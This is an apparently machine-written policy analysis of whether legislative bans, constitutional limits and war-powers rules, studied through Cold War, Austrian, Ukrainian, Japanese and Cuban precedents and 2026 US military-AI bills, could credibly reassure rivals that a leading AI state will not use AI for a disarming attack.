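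An independent prosecutor charged fourteen people and obtained eleven convictions, mainly for offences such as lying to Congress and obstructing its inquiries. Nobody was convicted of breaking the Boland amendment, which carried no criminal penalty. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others in December 1992. In one poll, Reagan's approval rating fell about 20 points in a month, but much of the anger was about selling weapons to Iran, and he served out his term. If this case shows the size of m in practice, m is far too small to deter a leader who expects to gain world dominance.

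The amendments gave Nicaragua's government no reason to feel safer. It built up its army and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, where it won in 1986. Even so, the ban did restrict the war. The contras were short of supplies for much of 1985 and 1986, and North's network was a poor substitute for the CIA. A funding ban might restrict a covert AI project less. Nobody could secretly raise enough from donors to train a frontier model, but running an existing model costs much less than feeding and arming thousands of guerrillas.

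### Bans that depended on the other side

With the anti-satellite ban, Congress tried to match Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union had last tested its anti-satellite weapon in June 1982, and in August 1983 Yuri Andropov told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put such weapons into space. In September 1985 an American fighter launched a missile that destroyed an old satellite. That December Congress denied money for any further test against an object in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted its own.

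Neither side tested its dedicated anti-satellite weapon against a target in space while the law was in force. In 1986 the Air Force twice fired its missile at the infrared light of stars, which gave engineers some of the data they wanted without aiming at what Congress meant by an "object in space". The Air Force cancelled the programme in 1988, partly because the ban had made testing difficult, and Congress let the clause lapse. A later ban on firing a ground-based laser at satellites expired in 1995, and in 1997 the Army fired the laser at an American satellite.

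Moscow had asked for this kind of restraint, and each side could check whether the other was holding back because both had radars that tracked objects in orbit. The condition also made the ban easier for Congress to accept, because a Soviet test would have released the United States at once. The law may not have caused the Soviet restraint, which had begun three years earlier, but each side had a reason to continue. A comparable AI clause would need an event that both governments could detect as easily as a missile striking a satellite. An AI system breaking into a command network may leave no trace that anyone can attribute with confidence.

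The nuclear-test ban had a similar condition, which released the United States sooner than the ban's supporters probably hoped. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in October 1991, and in October 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month halt. After that the law allowed up to fifteen tests until the end of September 1996, and then none "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test". George H. W. Bush opposed the clause but signed the bill, which also paid for projects he wanted, including a particle accelerator in Texas. Bill Clinton extended the halt and conducted none of the fifteen tests. Russia maintained its own moratorium, but China kept testing until July 1996, so the American law did not persuade every rival to stop at once.

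The American ban on nuclear testing ended automatically when India tested nuclear devices in May 1998. The law lifted the ban if any foreign state conducted a test, so India's test removed a legal limit that mattered mainly to Russia and China, neither of which had done anything to trigger the clause. An AI ban that lapsed whenever any country used AI in a certain way could end for an equally irrelevant reason.

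American restraint on testing has depended on presidential policy ever since. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Presidents of both parties still refrained from explosive tests for decades after the last one, in September 1992. One reason was that the weapons laboratories received money for supercomputers and giant lasers to check old warheads without exploding them, which made explosive tests less necessary. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. A president who wanted an explosive test would need money and months of preparation, but would not need Congress to repeal the 1992 law.

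The ban on low-yield weapons had no such condition. Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse wrote it into the defence act for fiscal 1994, and it barred the Energy Department from research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. It seems to have held, and the George W. Bush administration complained that it discouraged scientists from even exploring ideas. Congress repealed it in November 2003, when Republicans held both houses and the White House, but still required its specific approval before engineers could start developing such a weapon. In 2018 Congress approved development of a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and the Navy had deployed it by early 2020. There is little sign that Moscow or Beijing based any decision on the ban, and neither could observe whether scientists in American laboratories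 were obeying it.

### Where an AI ban would be weakest

Repeal is the least deceptive way for a ban on AI attacks to end, because it usually takes months and happens in public. Angola had years of warning that Reagan wanted the Clark Amendment repealed. But a warning helps a frightened rival only if the rival can act on it, and one thing it could do is attack before the repeal takes effect.

A narrow reading of a law is harder to predict because it can depend on a few words, such as "purpose" or "object in space". AI legislation already has gaps of this sort. The defence act for fiscal 2026 tells the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems against a common standard, but it leaves out any system with fewer than 500 users a year and any system still in research. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026) that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a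 few people. The requirement would therefore miss a system used only by a small team preparing a disarming strike.

A government can also get around a ban by using a different agency or someone else's money. A ban addressed to the secretary of defence leaves the CIA free to act, and a ban on spending by every agency could still leave a private company or an ally free to carry out the attack at its own expense. The Clark Amendment was better drafted in this respect than Boland, because it described the forbidden help instead of listing the agencies that might give it, but it still applied only to American assistance.

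Secrecy can defeat even a well-written ban. In the Nicaraguan case, Congress learned the truth only after a plane had crashed. Patell and Guest expect the Pentagon to put new AI-derived weapons under Special Access Programs, its security rules for the most sensitive projects. In a "waived" programme, the secretary can leave information out of the reports to Congress and brief only the leaders of the relevant committees and a few staff. Patell and Guest suggest barring this status for AI-derived weapons, perhaps by statute. More lawmakers could then notice a breach.

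### What American law forbids in military AI

Congress has so far required many reports from the Pentagon on its AI but imposed few prohibitions. The best-known provision is section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which Nextgov/FCW's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described as a "Statement of Policy". It declares that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, interfere with how weapons work or compromise the checking of orders from commanders, and that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons should still require positive human action. Its official title, given in Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins "Sense of Congress", the usual phrase for an opinion with no legal force. The section sets no penalty and withholds no money. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans should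 control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the section mostly records what both governments already wanted.

The other recent provisions require the Pentagon to report to Congress. Since fiscal 2024, it has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 act added yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must also notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive and give its reasons in an unclassified document. Basumallik and colleagues see Congress as building on its earlier requirements year by year. These requirements would help lawmakers decide whether to impose a ban, but they don't make any weapon or attack illegal.

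The same act created a steering committee to prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence, with a report due by 31 January 2027. Patell and Guest see the committee as an opportunity for the United States to promise not to use such systems for a first strike. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and as of the end of June, no public information showed whether it had met. The act also bans the government from using certain foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which does not reassure China.

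Much of what people take for law in this area is Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean a person must control each shot. According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, someone may assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it goes into service, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an "urgent military need". Patell and Guest add that weapons designed with AI may not fall under the directive, since a missile invented by an AI system need not be autonomous.

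The directive's future became uncertain in 2026. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. On 5 June President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. If companies must permit any lawful use, their contract terms no longer restrain the military, so what statutes prohibit matters much more.

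Several Democratic senators responded with bills. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorization. According to Congress Docket's summary, the defence secretary could waive the autonomous weapons ban for a particular system for a year at a time, after certifying to the defence committees that there were extraordinary national security circumstances. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would set similar limits and also forbid the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff introduced their own bills on human judgement and weapons safety within days.

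The version that got furthest came from Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* first makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under human oversight. It then bars the secretary of defence from using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, for tracking or targeting people in the United States without a warrant (with some exceptions), or for lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. On 10 June the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee put most of this into its defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to Liang, the bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Slotkin told NOTUS that the provisions would not have entered the base text if they had been controversial.

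Coons and Reed's text has several of the weaknesses that undid earlier bans. All three prohibitions apply "except as may be provided in another statute", so a government lawyer could search existing law for an exception, as Reagan's lawyers did. They bind the secretary of defence and do not mention the intelligence agencies. The bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" according to how dangerous a malfunction would be, but it doesn't specify what the human must do at either level. It exempts autonomous cyber capabilities from review if someone has reasonably judged them non-lethal. An official can also postpone an updated legal review during a real conflict or "for compelling national interest", when a rival would most want the review.

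Another exception would let the secretary use a weapon that no human continuously monitors, if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. A president might ignore such an objection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally cannot block executive action except by passing a law. According to a memo about the bill obtained by Axios, the Pentagon would also have to keep a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". That may be sensible for safety, but part of the restraint would end as the technology became more capable, when a foreign rival would have most to fear.

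Enforcement is also in doubt. The Senate committee's bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that these systems work as expected, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting. The House bill is weaker than the Senate committee's and would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress chooses detailed rules, it could have them expire after one or two years so that lawmakers can correct mistakes. This is reasonable for a fast-changing technology, but every year or two a rival would be unsure whether Congress would renew the rules that protect it.

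The larger problem is that none of these bills was designed to reassure rivals. They protect Americans from surveillance, and soldiers and civilians from badly supervised machines. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons reduces the risk of an accidental war, which any rival should welcome, but it leaves a deliberate attack as lawful as before. Slotkin's summary, the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), says that the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief". A Chinese official might fear that an American president will one day use an AI advantage to disarm China, and nothing in Coons and Reed's bill forbids that. The president could use AI to locate China's missile launchers and penetrate its command network, and then personally order the strike.

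Even these limited bans have had trouble becoming law. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported that the House passed its defence bill by only 216 votes to 212, after Republican leaders arranged to combine it later with a disputed measure on voter eligibility. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the Senate failed because it needed 60 votes and the result was 50 to 46 in favour. According to Legis1, Democrats had withheld their support because the president was fighting Iran without authorization from Congress. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

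## Constitutional limits adopted to satisfy foreign powers

Congress passed most of these bans for domestic reasons, and few foreign governments had asked for them. Austria, Ukraine and Japan, by contrast, adopted limits that a stronger power had demanded or clearly wanted. In 1898 the United States also promised by law not to annex Cuba, partly to answer suspicions abroad. These laws were written partly for a foreign audience, as a law to reassure an AI leader's rivals would be. They differed widely in how hard they were to change and in what else kept them in force.

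| Limit | Who wanted it | What a change required | What else upheld it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria's neutrality law | The Soviet Union | Two-thirds of the lower house | Soviet troops next door, and later its popularity at home | Since 1955 |
| Ukraine's non-bloc law | Russia | A simple majority in parliament | Public doubts about NATO, until 2014 | 2010–14 |
| Japan's Article 9 | The American occupation authorities | Two-thirds of both houses and a referendum | American protection and Japanese public opinion | Since 1947, with looser readings |
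| The Teller Amendment on Cuba | Cuban rebels and their American supporters | An ordinary act of Congress | American opponents of annexation | No annexation, but American control from 1901 |
| The Platt Amendment in Cuba's constitution | The United States | American consent | American troops | 1901–34 |

### Austria and Ukraine

American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied Austria since 1945. By early 1955, according to the reference work Country Studies, the Western powers and the Soviet Union each feared that the other was about to absorb its part of the country into a military bloc. In February the Soviet government unexpectedly signalled that it was ready to settle, and an Austrian delegation went to Moscow to negotiate in April. *Austria's Permanent Neutrality and the United Nations Organization* (1956) sets out the Moscow Memorandum of 15 April, in which the delegation agreed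 that Austria would declare permanent neutrality on the Swiss model, ask its parliament to confirm the declaration, and seek recognition and guarantees from other countries.

The four occupying powers and Austria signed the State Treaty, which restored Austrian independence, on 15 May 1955. Bischof recounts in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955* (1992) that Moscow agreed to leave neutrality out of the treaty so Austria could present it as its own choice. Austria's parliament passed the neutrality law on 26 October. In ICL's English text, *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), Austria acts "of her own free will" and promises never to join a military alliance or allow foreign bases on its territory.

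Austria is the clearest case of a great power giving up something valuable in return for a domestic law. Soviet forces held eastern Austria, and Austria in USA's *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)* notes that parliament acted only after the occupation soldiers had left. Moscow could risk leaving first because Austria had barely begun to form an army and Soviet troops remained in neighbouring Hungary. The law also required little change from Austria. Gehler describes the country as unofficially non-aligned from 1945, so the law mainly ruled out a later change of course.

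Western governments objected to the plan's guarantee of Austrian neutrality by all four powers because they thought it would give the Soviet Union an excuse to intervene, and Moscow dropped the guarantee. A leading AI state would probably object to a foreign guarantee of its own law for the same reason. Its rival would then have even less assurance than Moscow had, because the rival would have no army next door.

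The neutrality law is still in force 35 years after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had demanded it. Austrians grew attached to neutrality and made 26 October their national holiday, so the law gained supporters who did not care what Moscow wanted. Austria did come to interpret the law more narrowly. It joined the United Nations in December 1955, which Zecha (2015), in *Austrian Security Policy Documents*, treats as a departure from the Swiss model. It let American military equipment cross its territory during the Gulf War of 1991 and joined the European Union in 1995. But it has never joined NATO or hosted a foreign base, the two acts that the law named. Any foreign government could have seen either of them.

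Austria's neutrality satisfied Moscow because it suited Soviet interests. Hungary's government declared neutrality and left the Soviet alliance on 1 November 1956, and Soviet tanks attacked Budapest three days later.

In July 2010, Ukraine's parliament adopted a similar limit, a law committing the country to a "non-bloc" policy of joining no military alliance. Russia had strongly opposed Ukrainian membership of NATO, and the new president, Viktor Yanukovych, wanted better relations with Moscow. Many Ukrainians also opposed joining. The law was an ordinary statute, so the next majority could repeal it.

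In February 2014, after months of protests, Yanukovych fled. Russian soldiers seized Crimea within days, and Russia annexed it in March. The non-bloc law was in force throughout, and the new prime minister, Arseniy Yatsenyuk, said in March that joining NATO was not on the agenda. Parliament did not repeal the law until December, with 303 of a possible 450 votes. In 2019 it wrote the goal of NATO membership into the constitution.

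Vladimir Putin justified annexing Crimea partly by saying that NATO's navy might otherwise have come to Sevastopol, where Russia bases its Black Sea Fleet. If Putin meant this, Russia stopped trusting the law when the government that had passed it fell. The law may also have addressed the wrong fear, even though it set the limit Russia seemed to want. The crisis began over a trade and political agreement with the European Union, which the non-bloc policy allowed, and Russia may have cared more about losing its influence over Ukraine than about NATO. A leading AI state could make the same mistake by banning attacks on nuclear command networks when its rival actually feared economic ruin or political interference.

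An American draft peace plan of November 2025 would have required Ukraine to put a promise to stay out of NATO in its constitution, and NATO to adopt a rule against admitting Ukraine. Both would be harder to undo than Ukraine's 2010 non-bloc law. That law did nothing to restrain Russia, which is why Ukraine's government has insisted on security guarantees in return.

### Japan's Article 9

American officials drafted Japan's constitution in early 1946, while their forces occupied the country. In Article 9, Japan renounces war and says it will never maintain armed forces or "other war potential". An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and then a majority in a referendum. Japan has not amended the constitution in 80 years, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (November 2026).

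The United States soon wanted a looser limit. The Law Library of Congress's *Article 9 of the Constitution* describes how Washington gave up its policy of demilitarizing Japan and asked the country to help provide its own security. After the Korean War began in 1950, the occupation authorities ordered Japan to set up a police reserve, which became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Japanese governments said that Article 9 still permitted the minimum force needed for self-defense. By then the limit mattered more to China and Korea, which Japan had invaded or ruled, than to the United States, which had drafted it.

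Japan's constitution did not end Chinese fears of Japanese militarism. In 1971 Premier Zhou Enlai told Henry Kissinger he worried that it would revive, and Kissinger replied that the alliance with the United States held Japan back. If Kissinger was right, American bases did at least as much as the constitution to restrain Japan. A leading AI state would have no stronger ally to restrain it in this way.

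Japan also adopted limits that the constitution did not require. The best known are the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let them into the country. The cabinet proposed them in 1967 and the Diet confirmed them in 1971, as Lu (2026) recounts in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for China's state news agency, Xinhua. The principles are a policy, not a statute. During the Cold War, Japan secretly agreed that American ships carrying nuclear weapons could call at its ports under certain conditions, and a foreign ministry expert panel confirmed this only in 2010. For decades, foreign governments had no reliable way to check whether Japan was keeping the third principle.

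The biggest change to Article 9 came through reinterpretation. On 1 July 2014, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet decided that the article allowed Japan to fight when an attack on a close partner threatened Japan's own survival. In September 2015, the Diet passed laws to put this decision into effect. Neither step required a referendum, as an amendment would have.

China's foreign ministry responded in 2014 that people "cannot but question" whether Japan would leave its peaceful path, according to the Shanghai news site Shine. After the laws of 2015, a Xinhua editorial quoted in Nation's *China says Japan a threat to peace* accused Japan of breaking its post-war promise to the world. South Korea demanded that Japan do nothing affecting security on the Korean peninsula without its request or agreement, according to The Japan Times (2014). But Seoul did not openly oppose the new interpretation,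 partly because the United States supported it, according to ConstitutionNet's *South Korea and China urge Japan to maintain spirit of pacifist constitution* (2014). When Japan decided in 2022 to acquire weapons that could strike enemy territory, South Korea's foreign ministry said only that Seoul, Tokyo and Washington could discuss the question of South Korea's consent within their security cooperation, according to Asia Economy.

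South Koreans remember Japanese rule at least as bitterly as the Chinese remember Japanese invasion, but South Korea and Japan are both allies of the United States. The South Korean and Chinese governments seem to have judged the same legal change largely by their existing relations with Japan and the United States. So a leading AI state should not assume that its rival will react to a loophole as calmly as its allies do.

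Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is now loosening the remaining limits. In November 2025 Takaichi said that a crisis over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would let Japanese forces act under the existing interpretation (Small Wars Journal, 2026). China later accused the government of "reckless militarism" (ANU Japan Institute, *Defining a 'normal' country*). In April 2026 the cabinet lifted the ban on exporting lethal weapons. Takaichi also wants to amend Article 9, and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party won two-thirds of the lower house on its own in February (Sakaiya, 2026, *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*). But the text is safe for the moment, because the governing coalition lacks even a simple majority in the upper house and its two parties disagree about the new wording.

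The non-nuclear principles are easier to change. The government leans towards keeping all three but adding an exception that would let nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies, which is when Japan's neighbours would most want the ban to hold. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) traces the idea to March 2010, when Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, told a parliamentary committee that if Japan's security depended on a port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide and then explain itself to the public. Kommersant's *Беспринципная политика* (2026) reports that the government's review worries Russia, China and North Korea, and that most Japanese support the existing bans.

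Li Shuaiyu, a lecturer at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argues in China Military's *When Japan's promise of peace loses its credibility* (2026) that "a limit that binds only when it is convenient is not a commitment". Li is hardly a neutral judge, since Japan cites China's behaviour as a reason for rearming, but events in 2026 partly support the point. When President Trump asked allies to send warships to the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran, Takaichi promised to explain what Japanese law did and did not allow, as Michigan Public's *Japan's prime minister visits the White House under shadow of Iran war* (2026) reported. Yet the ruling party's policy chief told a broadcaster that sending ships was "not legally ruled out", according to Fortune (2026). Article 9 gave Takaichi a respectable way to put off an ally, but it left much of the decision to the government.

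Still, Japan has not fought a war since 1945, and every loosening of its constitutional limits so far has been public enough for its neighbours to protest. Rivals might get less warning if an AI law depended on the executive's interpretation, because the US government can keep its lawyers' opinions on military operations secret.

### When the stronger state makes the promise

Austria, Ukraine and occupied Japan were all much weaker than the power they were trying to satisfy, and this is the main objection to applying their experience to AI. If Austria had invited NATO to build bases, Soviet troops could have marched back in from Hungary. Nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage in a comparable way. Japan is a partial exception, because it regained its sovereignty in 1952, became one of the world's largest economies and could have built nuclear weapons. But Japan had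 less reason to want them under American protection, which it would have risked losing by building them.

The closest example of a dominant power binding itself is the American promise about Cuba. In April 1898 Congress authorized the use of force against Spain, which was fighting a rebellion on the island. Senator Henry Teller of Colorado added a clause in which the United States disclaimed any intention to exercise "sovereignty, jurisdiction, or control" over Cuba "except for the pacification thereof". The United States also promised to leave the island to its people once it was pacified.

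No foreign power could have forced Congress to promise, in the Teller Amendment, that the United States would not annex Cuba. Senator Teller told the Senate that European governments should have no grounds for saying that the United States was fighting for territory. The Cuban rebels' American lawyer had warned that the rebels would resist an intervention that ignored their independence, and after Congress made its promise, they helped American troops land. The amendment also had domestic support, including from sugar-beet growers who did not want Cuban sugar to enter the American market duty-free.

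The United States kept its promise in the narrowest sense. It did not annex Cuba, although its army occupied the island from January 1899 and no other country could have prevented annexation. By contrast, it annexed Hawaii in 1898 and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain under the peace treaty signed that December.

In March 1901 Congress attached the Platt Amendment to an army spending bill, describing it as fulfilling the promise of 1898. The amendment allowed the president to hand over Cuba only after the Cubans had accepted a list of conditions as part of their constitution. Cuba could not make treaties that impaired its independence or take on debts that its ordinary revenue could not cover. It had to sell or lease land for American naval stations and let the United States intervene to preserve Cuban independence and orderly government. Cuba's constitutional convention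 accepted these terms in June by 16 votes to 11, while American troops were still on the island. Leonard Wood, the American general who governed the island, admitted privately that the amendment left Cuba "little or no independence".

The United States occupied Cuba again from 1906 to 1909 and sent troops in 1912 and 1917. It gave up the right to intervene in 1934, when Franklin Roosevelt wanted better relations with Latin America, but it kept the naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

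The Teller Amendment still helped the Cubans. They had their own government by 1902, while Filipinos fought a long war against American rule and did not become independent until 1946. It is uncertain how much of this difference was due to the law. The Philippine war, which began in February 1899, gave Washington a strong reason to avoid another war against its former allies in Cuba, and the sugar-beet growers would have opposed annexation even without the law. This fits Levinson's argument that a commitment lasts when people with power at home want the promised outcome.

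For a rival of an AI leader, the Platt Amendment is the more worrying part of this history. A state with far better AI might not need to conquer a rival. By threatening an attack, it might be able to dictate the rival's treaties, military bases or AI programme, as Washington dictated Cuba's foreign relations. A statute that banned only attacks would still allow this. Patell and Guest's idea of restraint addresses this danger better because it also covers threats to an adversary's survival, though legislators would have to define such threats precisely enough for someone to recognize a breach.

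The exception for "pacification" also let the United States judge when Cuba was peaceful enough to govern itself, just as a self-defence exception would let a leading AI state judge when its promise applied. A rule requiring the legislature's consent would not have protected the Cubans either, because Congress made the promise in 1898 and passed the Platt Amendment less than three years later.

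## Requiring the legislature's consent

Congress could also leave AI attacks on other countries legal but require the president to get its consent first. American law already has such a rule for war in general, and the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has tested it for nine months. Germany's parliament has more control over military action than Congress does, and Britain's has less. All three systems developed around operations that need soldiers and take weeks, but a software attack might need no soldiers and finish in hours.

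### The 60-day clock

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often sent forces into combat without asking. In November 1973 Congress overrode Richard Nixon's veto to pass the War Powers Resolution, which is a binding statute despite its name. Anderson (2026) describes its main provisions in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*. A president who sends forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where fighting is clearly imminent, must report this to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress authorizes the operation, the president must end it within 60 days of the report or of the day the report was due. The president can extend this deadline by up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

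Legally, this deadline puts the burden on the president, because the operation has to end if Congress is deadlocked and doesn't authorize it. But the executive decides for itself whether the countdown has started, and if nobody can make it obey the deadline, the fighting can continue while Congress is deadlocked.

The 1973 law also let Congress order forces home at any time by a concurrent resolution, which passes both houses by simple majority and doesn't go to the president. The Supreme Court undermined this power in 1983, when it struck down a similar device in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. It held that Congress can bind the executive only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. Lawmakers who want a binding order must now use a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president who once needed half of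 one chamber to keep a war going now needs just over a third, or 34 senators. Donald Trump vetoed joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020, and Congress overrode neither veto.

### What counts as hostilities

Presidents of both parties have avoided the deadline by reading the law narrowly. American aircraft joined the bombing of Libya in March 2011 and were still flying there when the 60 days ran out in May. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" because the mission, the risk to American troops, the danger of escalation and the weapons used were all limited. The campaign continued until October. Three of Koh's four criteria concern what the attacker does and risks, and none covers how much damage the target suffers. An AI attack that disabled a country's command network without endangering any Americans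 could meet most of these criteria.

A second argument is that the Constitution itself lets the president order limited strikes without the legislature's approval. In April 2018 American, British and French missiles hit three chemical weapons sites in Syria. The Justice Department concluded that the president needed no approval, because the strikes served important national interests and their expected nature, scope and duration fell short of war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration took a similar position in June 2025, when American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites in one night. Both operations ended long before any deadline. Patell and Guest point out that the administration partly justified the Iranian strikes as helping to defend another country, and that a president could justify an AI attack in the same way.

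Presidents have also divided long campaigns into short ones. Joe Biden treated successive rounds of air strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria as separate operations, each with its own 60-day limit. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami slicing".

### The Iran war

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the attack. Congress had not authorized the attack. Trump reported it to Congress on 2 March, within the 48-hour deadline, but Manes (2026), in *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress*, notes that the report did not explain why the president had not asked for authorization first.

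The 60 days ended on 1 May. A ceasefire had begun on 7 April, and on the day of the deadline Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated". Yet the US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April American forces had fired on an Iranian ship to disable its engine. Three days after the letter, the navy began helping merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces reportedly attacked the navy more than ten times in two days.

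Anderson finds the president's argument hard to defend because the law also covers situations in which fighting is imminent, and Trump kept threatening to resume the war. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) summarizes a seminar for congressional staff at which Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, made the same objection and argued that the clock had never stopped. She also pointed out that Trump's letter stated outright that hostilities had begun on 28 February, a kind of admission that earlier presidents had avoided.

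Opponents of the war repeatedly forced votes on resolutions to withdraw American forces (Anderson, The Washington Times, 2026; NPR, *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*; IANS, *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For withdrawal | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | 213 | 214 |
| 30 April | Senate | 47 | 50 |
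| 14 May | House | 212 | 212 |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 |
| 15 September | House | 220 | 204 |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 |

On 23 June the Senate approved a concurrent resolution that the House had passed on 3 June. According to DeCamp's *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026), Congress had never before used this power to direct a president to end an unauthorized war. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the White House said the measure had "no significance". The fighting resumed on 7 July. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) reported that Trump blamed the resumption on Iranian attacks against commercial ships, and that his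 notice to Congress opened a new 60-day window. That window closed in September. The administration was still pursuing the war in late November, according to Anderson's *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026).

The war was unpopular throughout. In a mid-May New York Times-Siena poll, 64 percent of registered voters thought Trump had been wrong to start it (cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, and the war was widely seen as one reason. The Senate still rejected another resolution two weeks later. Even the new Democratic majorities that take office in January will lack the votes to end a filibuster, the Senate's delaying tactic, or to override a veto on their own.

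The law did have some influence. Susan Collins, a Republican senator, switched sides on 30 April and gave the missed deadline as her reason. After the deadline, two House Republicans voted against the war for the first time. Anderson argues that presidents practise "conspicuous compliance", adjusting the pace of operations so they can claim to obey the law, because a flagrant breach gives members of their own party a respectable reason to rebel. A long war also needs money. In May the administration was expected to ask Congress for nearly $100 billion, and a president who needs a spending bill can hardly veto it over the limits lawmakers attach.

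All these pressures build up over months, so they offer little to a government that fears a surprise attack. Khamenei died 62 days before the deadline. Rivals have followed the votes too. Iran's state-run Press TV covered the 3 June House vote in *House approves measure to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). Xinhua told Chinese readers in *US Senate passes resolution to curb Trump's war powers on Iran* (2026) that American news outlets considered the June resolution largely symbolic. An American negotiator who offered Beijing a congressional vote as protection against an AI attack would now have to explain why it would work better than it did with Iran.

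Courts are unlikely to enforce the 60-day limit if Congress cannot. Judges have dismissed every earlier suit to enforce it, often because Congress as a whole had not clearly opposed the president. Anderson thinks such a suit now has better prospects, especially if soldiers bring it, since they can show that an unlawful war endangers them personally. The June resolution put Congress in open conflict with the president, which judges had found missing in earlier cases, but the Senate's later votes made that conflict less clear. An AI attack would probably not endanger American soldiers, so nobody would have an equally good claim to sue.

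### Germany and Britain

The German parliament's consent is harder to avoid. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government must obtain the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house, before sending armed forces into operations abroad. The case concerned German participation in missions in the Adriatic, over Bosnia and in Somalia. Consent requires only a simple majority. Under a 2005 act, the government's request must state, among other things, the mission, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag cannot amend the request, but it can withdraw its consent later.

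The German rule is stronger chiefly because a party's parliamentary group can enforce it by taking the government to the Constitutional Court, which will decide the case on its merits. In early 2003, shortly before the Iraq war, Germany let its crews fly in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey without a parliamentary vote. The opposition Free Democrats sued, and in 2008 the court ruled that the government should have sought parliament's consent. The judgment came too late to affect the flights, but it established that later governments could not define an "armed operation" to suit themselves. No American court has made a similar ruling about a president's definition of "hostilities".

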